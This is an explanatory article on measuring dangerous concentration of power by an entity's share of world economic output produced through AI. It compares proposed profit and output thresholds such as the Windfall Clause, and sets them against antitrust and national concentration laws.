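# Share of world economic output controlled through AI as a measure of dangerous concentration

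## What an entity's share of world output is

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' GDP. An entity's share of world output is the part of GWP that one company, government or group produces or commands. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use this share to judge when control over AI has become dangerous. The question is how large a share a single company or government could produce through AI, whether a tenth, a third or half, before that became a danger in itself, whatever its leaders intended.

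Proposed danger points run from about 1% of GWP, counted in profits, to more than half of it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects GWP to pass $128 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart drawn from the IMF's October forecasts. In the same forecasts, the United States produces $32.64 trillion and China $21.55 trillion. A tenth of GWP is therefore about three fifths of China's output. A third is more than the United States produces, and half is more than the two countries produce together.

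The words "by means of AI" matter because a large producer has so far needed a large number of people. Rose Hadshar's overview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, gives the example of Amazon, which takes 1.5 million people to run and whose managers have to keep those people more or less willing. The owner of AI systems that could do the same work would not have to. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for the population, and that people whose work nobody needs lose that leverage. Hadshar estimates that about half of GWP, some $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and that AI able to do most jobs might eventually earn a similar fraction. That is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since competition between AI companies would split the money and push prices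 down.

The measure is useful mostly for practical reasons. Anyone can look up the size of the world economy in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), which covers each year from 2018 and includes projections to 2031, so an analyst can calculate shares for 2018 and 2031 in the same way. The calculation works equally well for a retailer, a finance ministry or an alliance, and it doesn't require access to anyone's models, as judging whose AI is furthest ahead would. Figures for the company's side of the fraction are less public. Outsiders relied mostly on leaks and occasional announcements for Anthropic's figures until it published a prospectus in October 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has postponed its own listing until 2027.

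### Output, sales and profit

GDP is the sum of all producers' value added, which is the value of what each one sells minus the cost of the goods and services it bought from others to make it. Subtracting those purchases avoids counting the same output twice. Suppose a farmer grows wheat without buying any inputs and sells it to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $4. Total sales are $7, but total value added is $1 + $1 + $2 = $4, which is the price of the bread.

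A firm's revenue is the total value of its sales in a year. 80,000 Hours gives Walmart's as $680 billion. Most of that money goes to suppliers. If Walmart spent three quarters of its revenue on goods for resale (an assumption, but a reasonable one for a discount retailer), its value added would be at most $170 billion, and less after paying for electricity and advertising. A share of GWP based on revenue can therefore be several times too high.

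A run rate estimates annual sales by multiplying a recent month's sales by 12 or a recent quarter's by four. It suits companies growing so fast that their last full year's sales are already out of date, but the result can depend heavily on the period chosen. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and about $11.6 billion in the second. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports from the company's filing that revenue for the nine months to 30 September was $33.2 billion, which leaves about $17 billion for the third quarter. Annualised, the three quarters give $19 billion, $46 billion and $68 billion. All three are valid run rates for 2026, but the last is a projection for a year that has not happened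 yet.

Profit is revenue minus costs, so it depends on which costs are counted. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, gives the company's net loss for the first half of 2026 as $80.7 billion, about five times its sales. Its operating loss, the shortfall from running the business, was only $693 million. Most of the difference was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued bonds that investors could convert into its shares, and when the shares became more valuable, it had to book the increase as a loss although it paid out no cash. By either measure, its profit as a share of GWP is negative. OpenAI's is too, since it lost $10.9 billion on operations in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A company that loses money can still have positive value added, because value added includes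 the wages it pays.

Output, revenue and profit are flows, measured per year, while wealth and market value are stocks, measured at one moment. Dividing a stock by GWP gives a percentage, but not a share of world output. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. That is just under 1% of GWP, while its annualised sales are about 0.03%. The valuation is so much larger because investors are paying for profits they hope to see over decades. Valuations can also change quickly. Cyprus Mail reported that some were valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week before. That drop equals 0.4% of GWP, with no corresponding fall in the company's output.

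Comparing wealth with annual output can still be useful. Amodei estimates that the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP at the time, equivalent to about $600 billion now, and notes that Elon Musk has passed it with roughly $700 billion. The comparison between the two men is fair because it measures both fortunes against one year's GDP, but it doesn't mean that Rockefeller produced 2% of American output. Amodei also imagines AI, chip and application companies with combined revenue of about $3 trillion a year and a combined value of about $30 trillion. Their revenue would be 2.3% of today's GWP. Mistakenly using their valuation instead would give 23%, making them seem nearly as large as the American economy.

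### Whose share it is, and in what sense

An entity here is any group of people that can act on a single decision, such as a company, a state, a bloc of states that act together, or a small group inside one of these. Defining the entity more broadly raises its share but usually weakens the claim that anyone directs that output. The United States, China, Germany and Japan together produce about half of gross world product, but this causes little concern about concentration because no one can give orders to all four.

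Defining the entity more narrowly can matter more. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that four of them are enough to decide an ordinary question. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's output could therefore be attributed to the company, to the seven founders or to four of them, though it is unclear how far the trust could restrain them. The share of world output would be the same in each case, but the concern about concentration would differ.

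Amodei ranks the actors he fears by their access to AI, existing political power and history of repression, rather than by output. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with competitive AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to draw up such a list. He says AI companies mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, which GDP does not measure.

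"Controls" in "controls a share of output" is equally ambiguous. It can mean that the entity produces the output, owns the producer, or could stop production. National accounts measure production, so Walmart's value added counts as Walmart's regardless of who owns its shares.

Ownership is harder to define, because a claim on a company's profits doesn't always come with matching power over its decisions. Each Anthropic founder may sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they hold at the listing without losing a say in the special share. Several investors can also own parts of the same company. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom are among the business partners in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares, so an analyst who credits every investor with all of Anthropic's output will count it several times.

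An entity can have power over output it neither makes nor owns if it can shut off something that output depends on. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. That shows how widely its models are used, but not how much those customers would lose if Anthropic withdrew them. Some could move to a rival within days, while others might have rebuilt whole departments around the product.

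An entity's share of world output can vary widely depending on how it is measured. Suppose a company adds 1% of GWP itself, holds majority stakes in businesses that add another 3%, and sells AI to customers who produce 20%. If the company cut those customers off, a quarter of their output would stop, even after they had done what they could to replace its AI. The company then produces 1% of GWP, controls 4% through ownership, and could shut off 5% that belongs to others. A headline could say with some truth that it "powers 20% of the world economy", but that figure is its customers' total output, not any of these three shares.

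### The shares in 2026

The table sets today's figures against the IMF's $128 trillion.

| Entity | What the figure counts | Amount | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | GDP (value added), 2026 forecast | $32.64 trillion | 25.5% |
| China | GDP (value added), 2026 forecast | $21.55 trillion | 16.8% |
| Walmart | Annual revenue, as 80,000 Hours gives it | $680 billion | 0.5% |
| Anthropic | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 times four | $68 billion | 0.05% |
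| OpenAI | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 times four (unnamed source) | $40 billion | 0.03% |
| OpenAI | Recurring-revenue run rate, September 2026 (unnamed sources) | nearly $70 billion | 0.05% |

Hadshar's overview opens by claiming that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company as much as 1%. The country figure is slightly too low at market exchange rates, where the United States produces just over a quarter. It did so on the IMF's April forecasts too, as Voronoi's *The $126T Global Economy in One Giant Chart* shows. The claim holds at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the fact that the same goods cost less in some countries than in others. On that basis the IMF puts the world economy at $222.8 trillion. American GDP hardly changes, because the adjusted dollars are based on American prices, so its share drops to about 15%. Market rates are better for comparing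 countries with companies, which buy their chips at market prices. However, as Financial Express' *India to overtake Japan as 4th-largest economy in 2027* notes, a country's rank at market rates can change when its currency moves, even if its output doesn't.

The part about companies is right, but it measures them by sales, while the part about countries uses value added. The claim uses "earns" for both. Hadshar's footnote divides Walmart's revenue of $680 billion by a world GDP of $110 trillion and gets about 0.6%. The conclusion still holds because Walmart's value added must be smaller than its revenue, so it is also below 1% of GWP. A company would need sales of $1.28 trillion to reach 1% today, nearly twice that Walmart figure.

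Anthropic's figures are firmer than OpenAI's because they come from its filing. OpenAI's $10 billion for the third quarter comes from a person who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously, and OpenAI declined to comment. The two companies have also historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times, which carried the Bloomberg report.

The higher OpenAI figure is harder to believe. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 29 September, reported that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, citing unnamed people who knew its finances. That is about $5.8 billion a month. If September brought in that much, July and August together brought in only the remaining $4.2 billion of the quarter's revenue, which is less per month than OpenAI was making in the spring. The "recurring revenue" probably included contracts that had not yet turned into sales, though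 nearly all the growth may have come in a few weeks. The $40 billion figure is therefore safer.

Either way the shares are tiny. Between April and October the IMF raised its forecast of GWP for 2026 from $126.3 trillion to more than $128 trillion, a revision about sixteen times the annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI combined. People watch these companies because their revenue is growing so fast. To reach sales equal to a tenth of today's GWP, Anthropic would have to grow about 190-fold from its third-quarter rate. At the 47% it grew between the second quarter and the third, that would take under three and a half years. At 10% a quarter, still very fast for a company of its size, it would take nearly fourteen. Anthropic's growth has already slowed, from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the company warned investors that it could slow further. Sales of that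 size would still overstate Anthropic's share of world output, because they would include the value of what it buys from other companies. It has purchase commitments and leases of $70.7 billion falling due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing. That is slightly more than its current annualised sales, and much of what the money buys will be other companies' output.

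## The thresholds that have been proposed and the danger each one marks

Anthropic and OpenAI each have revenue of roughly 0.05% of gross world product or less. Writers have proposed danger thresholds well above that, variously based on profits, revenue, personal fortunes or total output.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested an early threshold in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI company could promise in advance to share with all of humanity any profits above a very high ceiling, "say, a trillion dollars annually", while profits below it would go to shareholders as usual. Bostrom thought the promise would cost a company almost nothing, because any one company was very unlikely to reach the ceiling.

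A trillion dollars is a shrinking share of the world economy, though. According to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), it was about 1.4% of average GWP between 2008 and 2017, is 0.8% of this year's $128 trillion, and is projected to be about 0.6% in 2031. Inflation and ordinary growth reduce the share every year, and an AI boom would reduce it faster.

### Sharing out a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) turned Bostrom's suggestion into a contract that would bind a company that signed it to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. It counts profits before income tax and gives 1% of GWP, which is $1.28 trillion this year, as an indicative threshold for a windfall. It uses a share rather than a dollar sum because the economy might grow very fast, and a profit that looks astonishing today might then look modest.

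The payments work like income tax brackets. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above that. A company with profits of $2.56 trillion this year, or 2% of GWP, would owe nothing on the first $128 billion, $11.5 billion on the next $1.15 trillion and $256 billion on the remaining $1.28 trillion. The total is about $267 billion, a little over 10% of its profits.

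A company with profits at exactly 1% of world output would owe $11.5 billion, or 0.9% of those profits. O'Keefe and colleagues avoided a sudden jump in the bill at the 1% mark because it would give companies a reason to hold their profits just below the mark. The small payments due below 1% also give the charities receiving the money some practice, and make it harder for a company to claim later that it never meant to be bound.

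When they wrote, Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was the only existing company whose estimated profits exceeded 0.1% of GWP. Apple, the second most profitable company in 2018, made about 0.06%. They found no company in history that had reached 1%. They also found it hard to imagine profits above 10%, because even with a 20% profit margin the company would take half of all the revenue in the world. Its sales would actually equal half of GWP, which is a smaller share of world revenue because the world's sales add up to far more than GWP, but this is still implausible.

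Valenti (2026), in *The Intelligence Dividend*, proposes payments that start at a higher level of profit than in the 2020 schedule, with rates that rise sooner after that. A company would pay 1% of its profits above 0.25% of GWP, 10% above 0.5% and 25% above 1%. The money would go into a permanent fund that paid every citizen an equal dividend, as Alaska's oil fund does for its residents. A small fee on the electricity used by large AI data centres would start the fund. Valenti takes GWP to be $110 trillion, so payments would begin at profits of $275 billion. With GWP at $128 trillion, they would begin at $320 billion, and a company earning exactly 1% of GWP would owe $67 billion, nearly six times what it would owe under the 2020 schedule. Valenti is a product manager, not an economist, and when he posted the idea on a forum he said he was unsure about the numbers.

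Valenti claims that the most profitable companies in history earn roughly $100 billion a year, barely a third of the profit at which a company would start to owe his fund money. Aramco has earned much more. In 2022 it had income of 1,153 billion riyals before income taxes and zakat, a religious levy. At the fixed rate of 3.75 riyals to the dollar, that is about $307 billion, or 0.30% of that year's GWP of $102.7 trillion. On that figure, Aramco would have owed the fund about $500 million. Its reported net income for the year was $161.1 billion, or 0.16% of GWP, which is below Valenti's threshold but still well over $100 billion. Valenti writes only of "total profits" and doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether Aramco crossed the threshold.

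The mistake matters because Valenti says that crossing the threshold would be evidence that transformative AI had arrived, yet Aramco crossed it by selling oil in a year of high prices. Counting all of a company's profits avoids disputes over which ones came from AI, but then an oil shock, like an AI boom, can push a company over the threshold.

### Influence over government

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei distinguishes inequality from economic concentration of power, by which he means wealth so concentrated that a small group effectively controls government policy. He doesn't propose a threshold, but readers could easily mistake two of his figures for thresholds.

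Amodei imagines AI, chip and application companies together earning $3 trillion a year. In a footnote, he derives this figure by valuing all human labour at $60 trillion a year and supposing that one company supplies a quarter of the labour market at a fifth of what people cost. A quarter of $60 trillion is $15 trillion, and a fifth of that is $3 trillion. The footnote assigns this sum to one company, while the main text spreads it over three kinds of company. If rivals supplied the other three quarters of the market at the same price, the industry would earn $12 trillion, or 9.4% of GWP.

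The calculation estimates what AI could earn and does not show how much would be safe. It does show that revenue is a weak warning sign. The company would be doing work for which people would have earned $15 trillion, nearly 12% of GWP, but its sales would be only 2.3% of GWP. Charging less for the same work would lower that percentage further.

Amodei's other figure is Rockefeller's fortune, at about 2% of American GDP. He compares wealth with a year's output because a nation's total wealth is harder to measure than its GDP, and a person's income varies a lot from year to year. The comparison is reasonable for ranking fortunes in different periods, but it doesn't work well as a danger line, because Musk's fortune is already about 2.1% of American GDP. Either the danger has arrived, which Amodei half believes, or 2% is the wrong place to draw the line. Rockefeller's wealth also didn't stop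 the American government from breaking up his company, Standard Oil, in 1911.

The capture that Amodei describes doesn't seem to depend on anyone's share of the world economy, since it can happen inside one country even when that share is tiny. He points out that spending on AI data centres already accounts for a substantial part of American growth, which ties the government's interests to those of the technology companies. He thinks this explains why the companies hesitate to criticise the government and why the government opposes regulating AI.

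### Producing more than everyone else

Two much higher thresholds, 50% and 99% of GWP, come from arguments that whoever leads in AI might grow faster than everyone else for long enough to reach them through ordinary production and trade, without conquest. A country or company at 50% produces as much as everyone else combined, and one at 99% produces 99 times as much. If the rest of the world's output stayed constant, the United States, now at 25.5%, would have to grow to nearly three times its present size to reach 50% and about 290 times to reach 99%.

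Half of gross world product is a natural point to start worrying about what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. Beyond that point, the other countries couldn't outspend the leader even if they all worked together. But a country's share of output doesn't determine its military strength. A country with half of world output might still fear a smaller one's nuclear weapons, and a country with a tenth might have weapons that nobody else could stop.

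Bostrom also suggested that countries could agree to a sharing rule, under which any country that produced more than, say, 90% of world GDP would distribute the excess evenly among everyone. By then the rest of the world would be producing a ninth as much as that country and would have little means of enforcing the agreement. A 90% threshold might suit a rule about fairness, but it is far too high to protect anyone against domination.

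| Danger | Who uses the mark | The mark | What it counts | Size in 2026 | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair distribution | Bostrom | $1 trillion | A company's annual profits | 0.8% of GWP | The company shares everything above it with humanity |
| Unfair distribution | O’Keefe and colleagues | 0.1%, 1% and 10% of GWP | A company's annual pre-tax profits | $128 billion, $1.28 trillion and $12.8 trillion | The company donates 1%, 20% and 50% of the profits in each bracket |
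| Unfair distribution | Valenti | 0.25%, 0.5% and 1% of GWP | A company's total annual profits | $320 billion, $640 billion and $1.28 trillion | The company pays 1%, 10% and 25% of the profits in each bracket to a citizens' fund |
| Unfair distribution | Bostrom | 90% of GWP | A country's GDP | $115 trillion | The country shares the excess |
| Capture of government | Amodei | About $3 trillion | Combined annual revenue of AI, chip and application companies | 2.3% of GWP | Personal fortunes reach trillions of dollars |
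| Capture of government | Amodei | About 2% of American GDP | One person's wealth | About $650 billion | The fortune matches Rockefeller's |
| Domination | Writers on growth | 50% of GWP | One entity's output | $64 trillion | It matches the output of everyone else combined |
| Domination | Writers on growth | 99% of GWP | One entity's output | $127 trillion | Everyone else's output becomes negligible |

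### Why the numbers don't transfer

None of the authors derives a cut-off from the harm it is meant to prevent. Bostrom introduces both his trillion and his 90% with the word "say", as examples. O'Keefe and colleagues call their schedule illustrative rather than a firm proposal. Their reason for the 1% mark is that no company has ever made so much profit, but an unprecedented profit is not necessarily harmful, and harm might begin at a much lower share. The 50% mark has a clear arithmetical meaning, but it takes a further argument to show that producing half of the world's output lets anyone control the rest.

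A threshold for unfair distribution should be derived from what people stood to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues say that payments should be large enough to make a real difference to the problems that AI causes, but they don't estimate how large that is. Amodei's figures allow a rough test. Suppose his company kept about 85% of its $3 trillion in revenue as profit, an implausibly high margin, and so earned 2% of GWP. Under the clause, it would donate $267 billion, or about $32 for each person alive. The people it replaced would have lost up to $15 trillion in wages, more than 50 times as much. Cheaper goods would make up for some of that loss, so the comparison somewhat overstates the shortfall.

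A profit threshold detects a company that keeps the gains from AI, but it would miss mass unemployment in which the gains went to customers. Several companies that competed their profits away could replace just as many workers without owing anything.

A threshold based on gross world product (GWP) would be just as poor at detecting capture of a government. The 2020 schedule begins at profits of 0.1% of GWP, or $128 billion. That would be a quarter of GDP in a country that produced $512 billion a year, and a company earning that much there would probably have access to ministers. Because governments are national, a threshold for capture would need to use national output, and perhaps count political spending too.

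Profits also can't show that a government is using AI to dominate others, because a government doesn't earn a profit by putting AI in charge of its army and police. O'Keefe and colleagues include nations in their definition of a firm, but note that the calculation would need different units for anything that isn't run for profit.

Legislators have set thresholds too. Amodei notes that two recent AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, exempt companies with annual revenue under $500 million. That is about 0.0004% of GWP. The exemption is meant to spare small companies the paperwork, so it can't be used to judge what level of concentration is dangerous.

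### Objections to the Windfall Clause

The clause has attracted more scrutiny than any other threshold in the table, much of it from O'Keefe and colleagues themselves. One worry is that a company would hide its profits in a subsidiary that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would address this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of the whole group. A company might also pay the money out to shareholders first, but American law lets companies pay dividends only from what is left after accounting for their debts, and a binding clause would create a debt.

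A company might also sell its AI business to a company that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so the seller would owe a share of it. That works if the business is already earning a windfall. But a company that sold while success still looked unlikely would get a much lower price, perhaps too low to reach the 20% bracket, and the buyer would owe nothing on later profits.

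A company may find it easier still to avoid having profits. If it spends all its income on training larger models and hiring researchers, it can grow for years without making a profit, and a company trying to outgrow everyone else has a strong reason to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues mention market value as an alternative basis for the payments, because it is harder to push down without upsetting shareholders, but concede that a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. OpenAI already combines a high valuation with operating losses.

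### Investors and races

Investors might prefer companies that haven't signed the clause, since those would keep more of any windfall. The companies most willing to share would then find it harder to raise money and be less likely to win. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the donations in shares and giving new investors a prior claim on profits. This probably wouldn't help much, because a prior claim matters mainly when there isn't enough money to go round, and in a windfall there would be. If new shares were fully exempt from the clause, a company could issue so many that the clause covered almost nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid perverse incentives.

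*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) argues that a windfall clause could make an AI race safer. It uses a model that Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster if it wins. Safety takes time, so a company's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Companies also differ in enmity, which is how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 0.8, a company regards a rival's victory as 80% as bad as a disaster.

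When the companies know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its capability lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%.

Promising to give away part of the prize makes losing less painful, because some of the money goes to causes the losers also value. Suppose companies regard these donations as only 20% as bad as a disaster. If the winner gives away a fraction *t* of the prize, the enmity is multiplied by (1 − *t*)/(1 − 0.2*t*). Giving away 80% reduces the enmity from 0.8 to 0.19, which is less than the lead, so the winner can be completely safe.

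The 2020 schedule would have a much weaker effect. A company with profits of 2% of GWP gives away about 10% of them, which lowers the enmity to 0.73 and raises safety only from 0.25 to 0.27. Even in the highest bracket, a company gives away at most half of its profits. The schedule might distribute the proceeds of a race somewhat more fairly, but it would do little to slow the competitors.

Bova and colleagues also find that companies often do better by joining, especially when the race is dangerous. But in their version the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one company could block it by refusing. The prize in the model can stand for economic power as well as profits, and a company can give away its profits while keeping its power.

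### Taxes, courts and control

Governments could tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that a tax would have more democratic legitimacy and that companies might be more likely to pay it. But a tax would mostly benefit the country where the company was based, and by the time there was a windfall, the company could afford to lobby against the tax. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause. Valenti calls his proposal a tax. He would start with voluntary promises and follow them with legislation, partly because a donor can withdraw a gift and the public has no right to it.

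Another weakness of the voluntary version is that a company's willingness to sign should fall as its chances of a windfall rise. O'Keefe and colleagues point this out to calm fears that signing would look like a boast. They estimate that the clause would cost a company with a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060 about $650 million in today's terms, measured in 2010 dollars. At a 20% chance, the estimate is $13 billion. The companies most likely to earn a windfall are therefore the least likely to sign, so the time to persuade them is before anyone knows which ones they are.

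Directors of American companies have a duty to their shareholders, but the promise's low expected cost helps here, because a court would probably judge the promise by the cost expected when they made it. Enforcing it decades later would be harder. A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the company pay the other side's lawyers, and giving the charities access to any AI that would help the company in court. They don't claim that these measures would be enough if the rule of law had already broken down.

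A company that paid in full would still control its AI, and any shares it donated would carry no votes. O'Keefe and colleagues address who should benefit from advanced AI and explicitly leave the question of who should control it to others.

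## How a share of the whole economy differs from a share of a market

Governments have restrained large companies for more than a century, mostly by looking at each company's share of a single market. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) aims to stop companies from overcharging customers or shutting out rivals. A company can usually do either only if its customers have few alternatives, so regulators count the alternatives. A threshold based on GWP measures a company's size but not whether its customers have alternatives.

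### Concentration in one market

A regulator first has to decide what belongs in the market. American regulators usually imagine a single company selling everything in the proposed market and ask whether it could profitably raise its price by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to alternatives for the increase to be profitable, the proposed market is too narrow, and the regulator adds those alternatives.

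A company's market share is its sales as a percentage of the market's total sales. Regulators add up the squares of these percentages to get the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A market with one seller scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal sellers scores 100.

Suppose six companies sell access to advanced AI models and hold 30%, 25%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 5% of the market. The index is 900 + 625 + 400 + 100 + 100 + 25 = 2,150. If the two companies with 10% merged, they would add 400 to the index instead of 200, raising it by 200 to 2,350. Any merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares.

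Since 2023, the merger guidelines of the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission have presumed that a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. The merger of the two companies with 10% would meet both conditions. It would have met neither under the 2010 guidelines, which required an index above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200. According to *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the 1,800 cut-off also applied from 1982 to 2010.

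The agencies also presume that a merger is illegal if it gives one company more than 30% of the market and raises the index by more than 100 points. The 30% figure comes from a 1963 Supreme Court decision about a Philadelphia bank. Companies can try to rebut either presumption in court. Judges have mostly cited the 2023 guidelines for principles that older versions already contained, according to Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025).

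The index depends heavily on how the regulator defines the market. Suppose the six companies sell $100 billion of AI a year between them. A regulator might decide that their customers would switch just as readily to human contractors and ordinary software, which thousands of small firms sell for another $900 billion, and count those sales in the same market. Each AI company's market share would fall by 90%, and the index would drop from 2,150 to about 22. The largest company would still sell $30 billion a year, or 0.02% of GWP.

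### How the two measures can disagree

A company could be the only maker of a specialised valve, in a market worth $1 billion a year. That market's concentration index would be 10,000, the maximum, but the company's sales would be less than 0.001% of GWP.

A company could produce a tenth of the world's output while competing in every market with nine others of the same size. Each market would score 1,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, far below the American cut-off for a highly concentrated market. Yet the company would produce $12.8 trillion a year, more than any country except the United States and China.

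Mergers can widen the gap. Suppose the company with 10% of every market faced smaller rivals instead, and bought a rival with 4% in each. Each purchase would raise that market's index by 80, too little to trigger the presumption. Together, the purchases would raise the company's share of world output from 10% to 14%, an increase of $5.1 trillion a year. Regulators could still oppose the purchases on other grounds, but they would have to prove the harm without relying on the presumption.

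### The largest firms in the whole economy

Economists call the largest firms' share of a whole economy aggregate concentration. Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, made it a public concern in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They estimated that the 200 largest American corporations outside banking held about half the assets of all such corporations. Each had thousands of small shareholders, so its managers largely controlled it. Berle and Means thought corporations might one day rival or even replace the state as the dominant form of social organisation.

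In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann found that the largest 0.1% of American corporations held about 47% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 88% in the 2010s. Concentration rose most in industries that also grew faster, which suggests that economies of scale, rather than less competition, explain much of the rise.

These figures don't show that any one company is close to dominating the economy. The top 0.1% contains several thousand corporations, and they don't act together. Holding 88% of corporate assets is also different from producing 88% of output.

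### Laws that measure a firm against the economy

South Korea's competition act has one chapter on companies that dominate a market and another on "concentration of economic power" (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025). The chapter on economic power targets the chaebol, family-run groups such as Samsung with companies in many industries.

The act sets two levels, according to the English text that USTR, the American trade office, hosts on its website. A group with assets of at least 5 trillion won has to disclose who owns its companies, and their boards have to approve large deals with one another. A group whose assets reach 0.5% of South Korea's GDP faces further limits:

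- Two companies in the group may not own shares in each other.
- They may not add to circular shareholdings, in which A owns part of B, B owns part of C and C owns part of A.
- They may not guarantee one another's debts, and the group's financial companies have limited votes on the shares they hold.

The regulator can fine a company up to 20% of the value of shares it bought in breach of the rules, and can order it to sell them. The company can't vote those shares until it complies.

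South Korea has changed this threshold several times. From 1993 to 2001 it covered the 30 groups with the most assets, whatever their size, Asia Business Daily reported. It was then set at fixed sums in won until 2024, when it was linked to GDP, a system the same newspaper covers in *The Era of 100 Large Business Groups Begins*. In 2026 the threshold is 0.5% of GDP, or about 12 trillion won, and 47 groups exceed it. In 2018 it was lower, at 10 trillion won, but only 32 groups exceeded it.

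The test compares assets with GDP, so a group at the threshold doesn't necessarily produce 0.5% of the country's output. A lender and a software company with the same assets can have very different value added. The same rule applied to the world would cover any group with at least $640 billion in assets.

Designation has done more to reveal how the groups work than to change who runs them. Companies in the ten largest groups did 193 trillion won of business with other companies in their own group in 2025, nearly 70% of the total that 92 groups disclosed, according to The Korea Times' *Internal trading by top 10 chaebols account for 70% of disclosed transactions* (2025). Owner families held only 3.7% of the shares, but the groups' total internal holdings, including shares that affiliates held, had risen to about 62%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission Releases Status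 of Share Ownership*. These figures don't show whether the families would have had even more control without the law.

A rule about size also needs a way to decide whose size to count. The Korean regulator names a controlling person for each group and can add companies the group left out. In April 2026 it named Beomseok Kim, the American chairman of the retailer Coupang, in place of the company itself. Asia Business Daily's *KFTC Changes “Same Person” for the First Time in 5 Years* (2026) noted that the decision could affect relations with the United States. Asia Business Daily also reported that the regulator plans fines of up to 20 billion won for owners who file false information about their groups.

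Israel's Concentration Law of 2013 targeted pyramids, in which one company controls a second, which controls a third. If a family owns 51% of the first company and each company owns 51% of the next, the family controls all three, although its indirect stake in the third is only about 13%. According to a review for the Israeli parliament, *A Description and Analysis of the Implementation of the Concentration Law* (Botosh, 2020), such groups had come to control banks, oil refineries, telephone lines and media companies.

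The law required owners to dismantle the pyramids by December 2019. It also barred them from controlling both a large financial company, with more than 40 billion shekels of assets, and a large non-financial one, with more than 6 billion shekels of annual sales or credit. These thresholds are fixed sums, so they shrink relative to Israel's economy as it grows. A committee of senior officials considers aggregate concentration before the state sells companies or grants rights to essential infrastructure. By September 2019 the government had listed 75 groups for such checks.

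Botosh reports that 29 listed Israeli companies changed their ownership structure between 2013 and 2019, and 14 of them gave the law as a reason. Eight groups that had controlled both kinds of large company sold one kind or the other. The share of bank credit going to the 20 largest groups of borrowers fell from 54.6% in 2008 to 30.4% in 2017, but that period began before the law, and other reforms were under way. Some power moved to institutional investors such as pension funds, whose share of business credit rose from 18.4% to 21.3%.

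Botosh's claim that the law is the only one of its kind now seems too strong, because South Korea's act also limits layers of ownership and bars ordinary holding companies from owning most financial firms.

US law limits mergers between financial companies according to their share of the whole sector. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, forbids a financial company to merge with or buy another if the combined company would hold more than 10% of the liabilities of all financial companies. Liabilities are what a company owes, including a bank's deposits, so the cap addresses the damage that the company's failure could do. A bank may still pass 10% by attracting more customers. The law also exempts purchases of failing banks, which large banks are most likely to make during a crisis. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, bought First Republic in 2023 after regulators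 seized it, and the cap would not have stopped the purchase, whatever the size of the combined company.

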